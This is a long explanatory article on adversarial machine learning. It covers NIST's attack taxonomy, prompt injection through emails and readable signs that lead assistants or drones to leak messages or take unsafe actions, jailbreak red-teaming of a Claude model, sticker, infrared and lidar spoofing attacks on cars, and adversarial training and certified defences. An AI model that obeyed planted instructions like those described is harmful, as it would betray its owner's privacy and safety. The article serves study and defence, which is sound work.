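# Adversarial robustness and security of AI systems in consumer products and critical infrastructure

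## What counts as an attack on an AI system

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working as its makers intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attempts and the defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace it to work from 1988 and to two 2004 papers on fooling spam filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to alter an input so that a neural network would misclassify it. The concern now extends to phone assistants, web browsers, cars and the control rooms of power and water companies.

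The 2025 document, AI 100-2e2025, is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement methods and technical standards. Its authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British government AI institutes. It has no legal force. It gives security engineers and machine learning researchers a common vocabulary, because they had been using different words for the same attacks.

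### How a model comes by its behaviour

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model in a doorbell camera, for example, learns to distinguish people from parcels by training on thousands of correctly labeled pictures, not by following rules an engineer wrote. During training, a program feeds each picture to the model, which computes a score for each label from the pixel values. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct answer, and the program adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. After enough rounds, the maker fixes the parameters and ships the product. The doorbell then runs the same calculation on whatever its camera captures and reports the label with the highest score.

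The large language model behind a chatbot is trained in much the same way, but on a different task. It first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of documents, much of it from the internet. Developers then train it further on sample answers that people wrote and on people's rankings of alternative answers. The model writes by predicting one fragment, adding it to the text and predicting again. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as email, a browser or device controls. In most current agents, ordinary software passes the model's output to a tool, includes the result in the model's next input, and repeats this until the task is done.

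Building software this way makes it harder to secure. When a conventional program misbehaves, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and correct it. A trained model has no single line that defines "person", because the rule is spread across millions or billions of parameters. That rule is only as good as the examples it was learned from, so an input unlike them can produce almost any answer. Cryptographers can often prove, under stated conditions, that a cipher resists attack, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no security proofs of that strength exist for widely used machine learning algorithms. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

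An attacker can also steal a password or break into the server that runs the model. Any product has to withstand these attacks, which belong to ordinary cybersecurity. Adversarial machine learning covers attacks that exploit the learning itself.

### Goals, access and knowledge

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can test a claim that a product is secure, because it is unclear which attackers the product is supposed to resist.

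NIST's taxonomy has one branch for predictive AI and one for generative AI. Predictive AI picks a label or estimates a number, for example to recognise a face, filter spam or forecast tomorrow's demand for electricity. Generative AI produces new content such as text, images or computer code. Predictive systems still dominated industrial use in 2025, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Many attacks work on both kinds, but generative systems give attackers one additional goal and one additional form of access.

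Attackers share three goals across both branches. The first is to cause a wrong output, such as making a car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, which the taxonomy classifies under integrity. The second is to cause an outage, which it classifies under availability. The third is to obtain confidential information, which it calls privacy compromise. This information includes personal records from the training data, the contents of a mailbox that an assistant can open, and the model's own parameters. A fourth goal, misuse, applies only to generative systems, and means getting the system to produce something its owner has forbidden. In misuse, the attacker is often an ordinary user of the product, and the victim may be someone who has never used it.

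An attacker's access determines which of these goals they can pursue. Someone who can insert material into the training data can attempt data poisoning, which changes how the finished model behaves. Someone who can alter only a deployed model's inputs can make adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed so that the model gets them wrong. Query access, the ability to send inputs and read the answers as any customer can, is enough for many attempts to recover private data or copy a model. Control of the parameters or training code lets an attacker do more, and anyone who supplies ready-made models to other companies already has it.

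Generative systems add what NIST calls resource control: the power to edit a web page, document or email that the model will read later. It matters because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as one run of text. Prompt injection exploits this with text planted in content that an AI system reads, which the system then obeys as if it were an instruction. (NIST uses the longer name "indirect prompt injection", and keeps "direct" for attacks that the user types in.)

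The last part of a threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can only use the product as a customer would. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Testers use the white-box assumption even for commercial products whose makers keep the model secret, because it shows how the system fares in the worst case and because secrecy is a weak defence. An attacker can build a substitute model and develop an attack on it that often works on the original too.

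Real attackers may not need the optimisation methods described in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the counterfeit websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images instead of using optimisation methods. A threat model that includes only mathematically sophisticated attackers would exclude these attacks.

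### One household assistant, attack by attack

A hypothetical home assistant runs on a kitchen speaker. It monitors the doorbell camera, reads the owner's email and calendar, and can unlock the front door and pay with a stored card. The doorbell's person detector is predictive AI and the conversational part is generative AI, so the product has the weaknesses of both. The table lists one entry point for each main class of attack.

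| Class of attack | What the attacker controls | Entry point | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (an adversarial example) | What the deployed model sees | The scene in front of the doorbell camera | The detector overlooks a person |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Public web pages that the maker collects for training | The model learns a false or harmful response |
| Model poisoning | The parameters | A ready-made model that the maker takes from a supplier | A backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger |
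| Energy-latency attack | Queries | Requests that demand unusually heavy computation | Slow answers or none |
| Privacy attack | Queries | The maker's public interface to the model | The attacker infers whose recordings were in the training data |
| Direct prompting | The conversation | The user's own chat with the assistant | Output that the maker has forbidden |
| Prompt injection | Content that the assistant reads | An incoming email | The assistant forwards private messages |

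One class of attack can serve several goals. Planted text in an email could also cause an outage by stating that the assistant may not use its search tool, or a wrong output by making it give a false summary. The classes also differ in what an attacker needs. Poisoning a model requires access at the maker or somewhere in its supply chain, while prompt injection may require only the owner's email address. An error in one component can also affect another. If the person detector misidentifies who is at the door, the conversational model will rely on that mistake when it decides whether to unlock.

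Assistants with much of this access are already on the market. Meta released Muse, a personal agent that browses the web, sends email and books travel, on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Zuckerberg also named connecting the agent to email or calendars as a popular use (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). Purchases go through a connector from Plaid, which links payment apps to bank accounts.

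People can set up an agent without relying on it. According to internal Meta data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. Those figures date from a few weeks after the launch, so they probably understate use by the time Zuckerberg spoke. Either count is large for a product that was less than two months old.

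OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. They launched in September 2026 on a $100-a-month plan. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 and extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that act before the user asks, for example by noticing a rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. They can sign in to websites through a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). They will soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). This would give outsiders another way to put text in front of them unless OpenAI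 restricts who may write.

Subscribers in the United States approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. That check protects the owner's money, but it does not by itself stop an agent from passing on what it has read in the owner's mailbox.

### Accuracy, robustness and safety

A maker who reports that a detector is 99% accurate has said little about how it will fare under attack. Accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs. Robustness concerns the worst input that an attacker can find. For a model *f*, an input *x* and its correct label *y*, the two quantities are

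$$\text{accuracy}=\Pr\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\Pr\big[f(x')=y\ \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\big]$$

where *d* measures how far the altered input *x′* lies from the original and *ε* is the largest change that the threat model allows. A single bad *x′* within that distance is enough to make the model fail on *x*.

Tests with random noise can miss errors that an attacker would find. Suppose that, for one photograph, one in every billion small changes turns "person" into "parcel". A tester who adds random noise ten thousand times will almost certainly see no error, but an attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate which way to change the pixels. Rain on the lens and a crackling microphone are also noise in this sense. Makers have to cope with such noise, but Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary from their taxonomy.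 They also report that systems tuned for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, and that hardening a system can lower its ordinary accuracy, so a buyer needs figures for both ordinary accuracy and performance under attack.

Security is also different from physical safety, which is freedom from harm to people and property, whatever the cause. If a heating controller relies on a broken thermometer and lets the pipes freeze, that is a safety failure without an attacker. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification, some with masks and deepfakes, by people seeking unemployment benefits. Those were attacks on security that put public money at risk. The two concerns overlap when an AI system controls equipment that can injure people or damage property. Even then, methods for one do not automatically work for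 the other. For example, safety engineers often estimate how rarely two components will fail at the same time by chance, but an attacker can cause both to fail at once.

### Attack success rate and the adaptive attacker

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. If 12 of 200 planted emails make an assistant forward a message, the rate is 6%. The rate can't be interpreted without its threat model, because it depends on what counts as success, how many tries the attacker gets and which attacks the tester chose. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons use rates that don't measure the same thing.

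A low attack success rate misleads most easily through the choice of attacks. Prompts drawn from a fixed list never change in response to the defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) contrasts such prompts with an attacker who reads each reply and revises the next attempt, learning where the defence fails. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that a fair test should let this attacker use considerable resources.

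*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the difference into mathematics. Let *a* be an attack that rewrites a request *x*, let *h* be the system's response, and let Impact equal 1 if the response is a bad one and 0 if not. Then

$$V_{\text{worst}}=\sup_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Impact}(h(a(x)))\big]$$

$$V_{\text{opt-adapt}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a}\ \text{Impact}(h(a(x)))\Big]$$

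In the upper formula, the attacker uses the same attack on every request, while in the lower one the attacker picks the best attack for each request. Suppose there are ten requests and three attacks, and each attack works on three requests that the other two fail on. Any single attack succeeds 30% of the time, but an attacker who picks the best one for each request succeeds 90% of the time.

An upgraded release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model now several generations old, resisted the hijacking attacks from earlier government tests much better than its predecessor had. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and British colleagues then ran a red teaming exercise, an authorised attack to find weaknesses. The measured attack success rate rose sharply when the teams used new attacks built for that particular model. The upgrade had therefore made the old test a less useful measure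 of the model's security.

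## How altered objects mislead cameras and sensors

A car's camera recognises a stop sign much as a doorbell camera recognises a person, by picking the label with the highest score. An attacker makes an adversarial example by altering the picture, or the object itself, until a wrong label scores highest, even though a person would still see a stop sign.

### Why a small change is enough

A simple model might tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign by multiplying every pixel value by a fixed weight and adding up the products. It answers "stop sign" if the total is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. A colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels holds 120,000 values between 0 and 1. In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the total for the picture is 3. Nobody would notice if every value changed by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. If the steps go up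 and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.014. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each step so that it lowers the total. Together the steps then lower it by 120,000 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 4.7, which changes the model's answer to "speed limit".

An attacker can also change only one patch of the picture, but by as much as the colours allow. In the same toy model, a patch that covers 2% of the picture holds 2,400 values. Shifting each by 0.5 in the harmful direction moves the lead by 12.

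Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but for small changes to any one picture they behave roughly like one. Attackers find the harmful direction by turning the training method round: they keep the parameters fixed and adjust the picture to raise the loss:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct label, *L* the loss function and *δ* the change. The set *Δ* contains every change that the threat model allows. For an invisible digital change, *Δ* could be every change that moves no pixel value by more than *ε*. For a sticker, it is every printable pattern confined to one region. The attack succeeds if the model's label for *x* + *δ* is no longer *y*. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) also describes a targeted version, in which the attacker chooses a particular wrong label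 and lowers the loss for that label instead. The main defences, adversarial training and certificates, are meant to leave no successful change in *Δ*.

### What a printed sticker has to survive

Someone who edits an image file controls exactly what the model receives, but a printer, daylight, a lens and an image sensor all alter a sticker before it reaches the model. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared patches inserted into a picture with the same patches printed on stickers. The colours differed even with an industrial printer priced at about $35,000. Cameras also add variation. When the researchers photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds, consecutive pictures differed, in one case at 72% of the pixels.

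A road sign looks different to a car's camera as the car approaches. For a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a sign 75 centimetres wide spans about 25 pixels at 50 metres and 125 pixels at 10 metres, so fine detail that matters at close range is lost at long range. The viewing angle also changes, and the light depends on the hour and the weather. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which reports experiments on robots, attributes the gap between simulated and physical attacks to clutter, noise, motion blur and stronger perspective distortion.

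Attackers respond by optimising for many views at once:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(t(x+\delta),\,y)\big]$$

Each *t* is one way of seeing the sign, for example from 30 metres away and slightly to the left at dusk, and *T* is the range of views the attacker expects. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. A pattern that works tolerably across all these views usually has to be bolder than one made for a single view. Morgulis and colleagues found that changes to signs had to be relatively aggressive to survive resizing and printing.

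A team at the car-electronics company Harman could not see inside the commercial system they wanted to fool, so they trained their own classifiers on photographs of German speed limit signs. They made altered signs that fooled those classifiers, then drove a production car past printed copies. They had first guessed that fewer than 5% of the signs would also fool the car, but they reported that altered signs could do so consistently in real driving conditions. Most later work on traffic signs tested models from the research literature, so it did not establish how many cars on sale shared the weakness.

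### Thirty tests on cars that people can buy

Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on four unnamed commercial car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tried 30 combinations of attack, car and sign-recognition function, running each three times at 5 miles an hour in sunshine. Two combinations succeeded (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% reported in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of one car, where the attacks worked every time.

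Part of the explanation is probably a design that the team found in three of the four cars and named spatial memorization. Once the software has recognised a sign, it stores the sign until the car has passed that spot, even if the camera no longer detects it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to prevent every detection on the approach, while a single false detection is enough to make the car register a sign that isn't there.

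Let *pᵢ* be the chance that a hiding attack works at detection moment *i*, and *qᵢ* the chance that a false sign registers at that moment. If the moments are independent, then over *n* of them

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$$

Suppose that a hiding sticker works 90% of the time at each moment, and a false sign only 10% of the time.

| Detection moments | Real sign stays hidden throughout | False sign registers at least once |
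|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Over ten moments, the attack that looked nine times better becomes the less effective of the two. To have a 90% chance of keeping a sign hidden through all ten, a sticker would have to work about 99% of the time at each one. A paper that reports the share of individual frames in which a detector missed the sign can therefore be very misleading about how a car that remembers the signs it detects would behave.

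Assuming independence is convenient but unrealistic. Successive frames show nearly the same picture, so a sticker that works in one frame will often work in the next. If the ten moments were completely dependent on each other, they would count as one, and the figures would return to 90% and 10%. The figures for real cars lie somewhere between these and the ones that assume independence.

Test speed matters for the same reason. A car at 30 miles an hour covers the approach in a sixth of the time it takes at 5, so its software gets about a sixth as many looks at the sign. If ten looks shrink to two, the success rate of the hiding attack in the example rises from 35% to 81%, assuming the sticker is equally likely to fool the software on each look. The slow runs may therefore have made hiding attacks seem weaker than they would be at town speeds, although motion blur could make the sticker less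 effective.

### From a wrong output to a crash

A self-driving system detects objects, tracks them from frame to frame, combines readings from different sensors (sensor fusion), plans a path, and controls the steering and brakes. Any of the steps besides detection can keep a detector's mistake from affecting how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but could still leave the car's driving unaffected when tracking, planning and control were running.

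*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes when such attacks lead to collisions. Hiding an object from lidar, the laser sensor on many driverless cars, leads to a collision if the car relies mainly on lidar when fusing data from its sensors, the attack continues with few gaps, and it takes effect close to the object. If the car gives more weight to a camera that still detects the object, the attack may not cause a collision.

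The choice of measure can hide whether an attack works. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests four driving planners on recorded drives. These models turn camera images into a path. On one representative drive, a patch optimised to cause collisions had a 100% attack success rate against all four. Across all the recorded drives, one of the planners had a collision rate of at most 3.7% under patch attack. A patch of random texture also scored 100% against one model on the single drive, but the collision rate did not change. The researchers dismissed that score as spurious. A reader who saw only the attack success rates could not tell the working attack from the random texture. The 3.7% collision rate does not prove that planner is robust either, because it did far worse when the researchers altered its input digitally.

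### Driving models that read and reason

Some newer systems merge several of these steps in a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. For example, it may describe the road ahead and recommend braking. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested three such open research models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the driving simulator CARLA for *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026). In one scene, the car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walks across, and the attacker controls the advertisement on a bus shelter. In the other, the car drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier and passes a billboard that the attacker controls.

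With the altered advertisements, the models recommended the attacker's chosen unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames. Without them, the models made inappropriate recommendations 3.8% to 6.3% of the time. The pedestrian appeared in 92% of Dolphins' normal scene descriptions and 21% of those under attack. The pedestrian still appeared in 48% of LeapVAD's descriptions under attack, but that did not reliably lead to a safe recommendation.

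The failures also came in unbroken runs, averaging six to eight frames sampled half a second apart, so a rule that waits for three to five frames to agree would not have filtered them out. Failures in successive frames are far from independent, so repeated looks give less protection here than in the worked example.

An attacker may not need to know which model a car uses. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, made patches for each of the same three models and tried them on the other two. In the crosswalk scene, patches succeeded 72% to 84% of the time on the model they were made for and 58% to 72% on the others. Attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time when the team combined the three models' answers. The team traced most of the weakness to the vision encoder, the component that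 turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Patches transferred especially well between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which have related encoders. A carmaker that adds a second model as a check gains less if both models use similar encoders.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) left the camera images unchanged but garbled the text instructions, as a faulty speech recogniser might, without changing their meaning. In a simulator where each driving decision affected the next scene, up to 72% of attacked drives strayed well beyond the model's normal error for a sustained stretch. Collisions, departures from the road and wrong-lane driving also became more frequent. The written reasoning was a poor guide to trouble because it sometimes changed when the path did not, and sometimes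 barely changed when the path did. Filtering the incoming text with simple rules removed much of the problem.

Two further studies tested more ambitious attacks, which control where a vehicle goes. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a hostile car drives in front of the victim's car and displays patterns that steer the victim's car, turn by turn, to a destination the attacker chose. This worked on 34 of 39 simulated pairs of routes, and the physical test used a small model car. *CHAI* (2025) injects prompts into vision-language models through signs they can read, so it needs no hidden pattern. A sign that declared a hazardous roof safe diverted a simulated drone to that roof in 92% of runs.

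### Lasers against a moving car

Lidar measures distance by sending laser pulses and timing their reflections. In a spoofing attack, someone fires other pulses at the sensor so that it detects objects that do not exist or misses real ones. Earlier experiments had tested cars moving at 5 km/h at most. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in February 2025, describes roadside equipment that could follow the lidar on an approaching car from about 110 metres away. The researchers tested their equipment on a closed private road, where a person drove the car at up to 60 km/h and a pedestrian stood beside the lane.

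The attack hid the pedestrian from one recent lidar in at least 96% of measurements until the car, travelling at 60 km/h, was 20 metres away. The braking distance at that speed is about 20 metres, excluding reaction time. A second lidar uses pulse fingerprinting, which marks its pulses so that it can recognise them when they return. An adapted attack on this lidar succeeded every time beyond 40 metres but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. The closer-range result is hard to interpret because, even without an attack, the detection software found the pedestrian in only 49% of measurements at that range.

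A person was driving in those runs, so they showed only that the sensing failed. To see what a complete system would do, the team used a small self-driving test platform running Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, at 5 km/h, it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there until the attack ended. Sato and colleagues could not test a self-driving vehicle at high speed, and they note that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures. They alerted companies that use lidar before publishing.

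Lidar makers can vary the timing of the pulses, which defeats attacks that depend on predicting where the sensor is scanning. They can also make the pulse fingerprints more elaborate, but this needs more laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Sato and colleagues expect software could recognise the distinctive noise of a removal attack, and they advise slowing down when it does. Cameras and radar can be used to check the lidar, but each has known weaknesses.

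Spoofing can also mislead a car about where it is. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attacked the software that works out a vehicle's position from lidar, then built a defence that uses the vehicle's motion sensors to detect the attack and limit the error. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) showed in real-world experiments that ordinary mirrors can add objects to lidar data or remove them without a laser. A mirror returns the sensor's own pulses, so fingerprinting would probably accept them.

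### How far the results carry over to cars on sale

Fernandez and colleagues justify using a simulator by saying that weaknesses found there reliably transfer to physical systems, and cite papers from 2017 and 2020. They also call for closed-course tests with physical displays, which they have not yet run. More recent measurements suggest that attacks lose some of their effect outside the simulator. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a camouflage pattern designed in CARLA to hide a vehicle from detectors. On a 1:18 scale model, its success rate fell to 66–73%, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. That rate is still high, but the targets were detection models, not complete cars. The 2 successes in 30 on commercial cars are a much steeper drop.

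No published factor converts an attack's success rate in a simulator into a risk on the road. Simulator tests can show that a weakness exists, which of two models is more vulnerable, and whether a repair helps. Fernandez and colleagues tested three research models that use a single camera. Their results measure what a model recommends in a frame, and are weak evidence of how a production car would behave, since it may also have sign memory, radar and separate emergency braking.

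On one reading, researchers have overstated the danger. They built attacks for academic models, measured success on individual frames, and inferred a threat to traffic that mostly disappeared when somebody tried the stickers on real cars. Someone who wants to cause an accident could also use cruder means, such as taking down the stop sign. Sato and colleagues reply that an attacker may want to damage the reputation of self-driving services, and that attacking the technology would do this better than throwing rocks.

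The same 30 tests also suggest that a closed system can be considered safe only as of its last test. The 6.67% is an average over cars and functions, but in one car model the stop-sign function failed every time. The study withheld the names, so owners of that model had no way to know. A software update could remove that weakness or introduce another. Carmakers are subject to vehicle cybersecurity rules, but outsiders still cannot inspect the AI model inside the car.

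In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs. People cannot see the patterns, but many car cameras can, because makers often leave out infrared filters to save money and improve night vision. In physical tests on sign-recognition models, success rates reached 100%, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The equipment cost less than $50. The team informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, among others. They also built a detector for the patterns that achieved an F1 score of up to 99%, a measure that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms.

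The published stickers failed on most of the cars that Wang and colleagues tried, so they probably pose a limited risk to drivers today. But this result is a poor basis for a carmaker's safety claim, because the 30 tests used attacks that other researchers had designed for other models. The tests do not show how a car would fare against someone who bought the same model of car and kept adjusting the sticker until it worked.

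## Training and certifying models against altered inputs

In adversarial training, a developer searches for alterations that fool the model before an attacker finds them, and trains the model on them. This makes attacks harder but does not prove that none remain. A certificate proves that a model's answer cannot change for any input within a stated distance of a given one. Both defences assume a limit on how far an attacker can change the input, and a sticker on a road sign exceeds most of the limits that researchers use.

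### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each picture as it is. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and the other symbols mean the same as in the attacker's formula for altering a picture. The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimization outside them.

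The training program works on the two problems in turn. For each picture, it starts from a random permitted change and calculates how a slight increase in each pixel value would affect the loss. It then moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, and repeats the calculation and step. Mądry and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as horses and ships. They took seven steps of 2 levels each on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and kept every value within 8 levels of the original.

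The program next treats the altered picture as an ordinary training example with its correct label, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on it. Each time the same picture comes up again, the program has to search for a new alteration because the model has changed. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, implies that lowering the loss at the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact worst input. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

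A weak inner search gives poor protection. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks using a single large step, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of pictures that this attack produces but had no resistance to a longer search. The network they trained with seven steps classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step attack and 56.1% under a one-step attack, so a tester who used only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by about ten points.

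If training could push the true worst-case loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the model on those pictures. But the search for a bad change may miss the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on each of a few pictures and repeatedly found similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using the same kind of gradient information would do much better. The similar losses are good evidence for this, but they are not a certificate that no permitted change would fool the model.

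### The price in computing and accuracy

A typical ten-step inner search multiplies the computation in each training step by about nine, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier needed 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and it classified 74% of images correctly under attack. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

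More computing power would not bring the figure to 100% either. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some changes within 8 grey levels had made a picture look like something else. A model that keeps the original label on such a picture is arguably wrong. The 8-level limit is a convenient but imperfect approximation of what a person would not notice.

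RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened models with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. When attacks can change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of pictures correctly. This is barely above the 74% from 2024, and none of the 98 models in that category is newer than 2024. The same model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

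The table shows averages for all models in each category. CIFAR-100 contains small pictures in 100 categories, and ImageNet contains full-size photographs in 1,000 categories. "Total distance" is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The last column compares each model's accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design.

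| Pictures and limit on the change | Models | Correct, unaltered | Correct, under attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 grey levels per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

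About half of these comparisons use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact design. With exact matches only, the average loss ranges from 4 to 14 points. Bunzel complains that papers on robust models rarely report this loss, so a company can't tell whether a model with 84% accuracy has lost 2 points or 10.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. Based on the ImageNet averages, and assuming an ordinary model fails on every attacked picture, the hardened model makes about 85 more errors per 1,000 unaltered pictures and about 467 fewer per 1,000 attacked ones. It makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 15% of all pictures are under attack, which is far more than a doorbell or a car is likely to encounter. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the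 break-even point drops to about 0.2%. Because attackers can choose when to act, giving their errors extra weight is reasonable for a car, but less so for a photo album.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reported that models trained this way mainly resist the kind of change they were trained on. A developer can add stickers to the permitted set *Δ* to protect against them, but the inner search then has to try positions as well as patterns.

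*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls adversarial training impractical for large vision-language driving models because it takes too much computing and lowers accuracy. Its defence leaves the driving model's parameters unchanged and puts a detector in front of the model to sort images into clean ones, ones with a patch, and ones with faint changes all over. The system greys out patches and counters faint changes by adjusting the model's text instructions. The average improvement was 3.83% against patches and 1.06% against faint changes. These gains are small compared with the failures that patches cause in these models.

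### A certificate by majority vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a robustness guarantee for a method that builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every value in them, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. It then runs the existing classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The developer first trains the existing classifier on noisy pictures, since it would otherwise label them badly.

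The vote is hard to overturn because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. Picture the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the original. An attacker who alters the picture slightly shifts the whole cloud slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. If 90% of the old cloud came out as "stop sign", a small shift cannot bring that share below half. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible case, in which a flat boundary between labels lies at right angles to the shift. They proved that the winning label stays the same for every change whose total distance is less than

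$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

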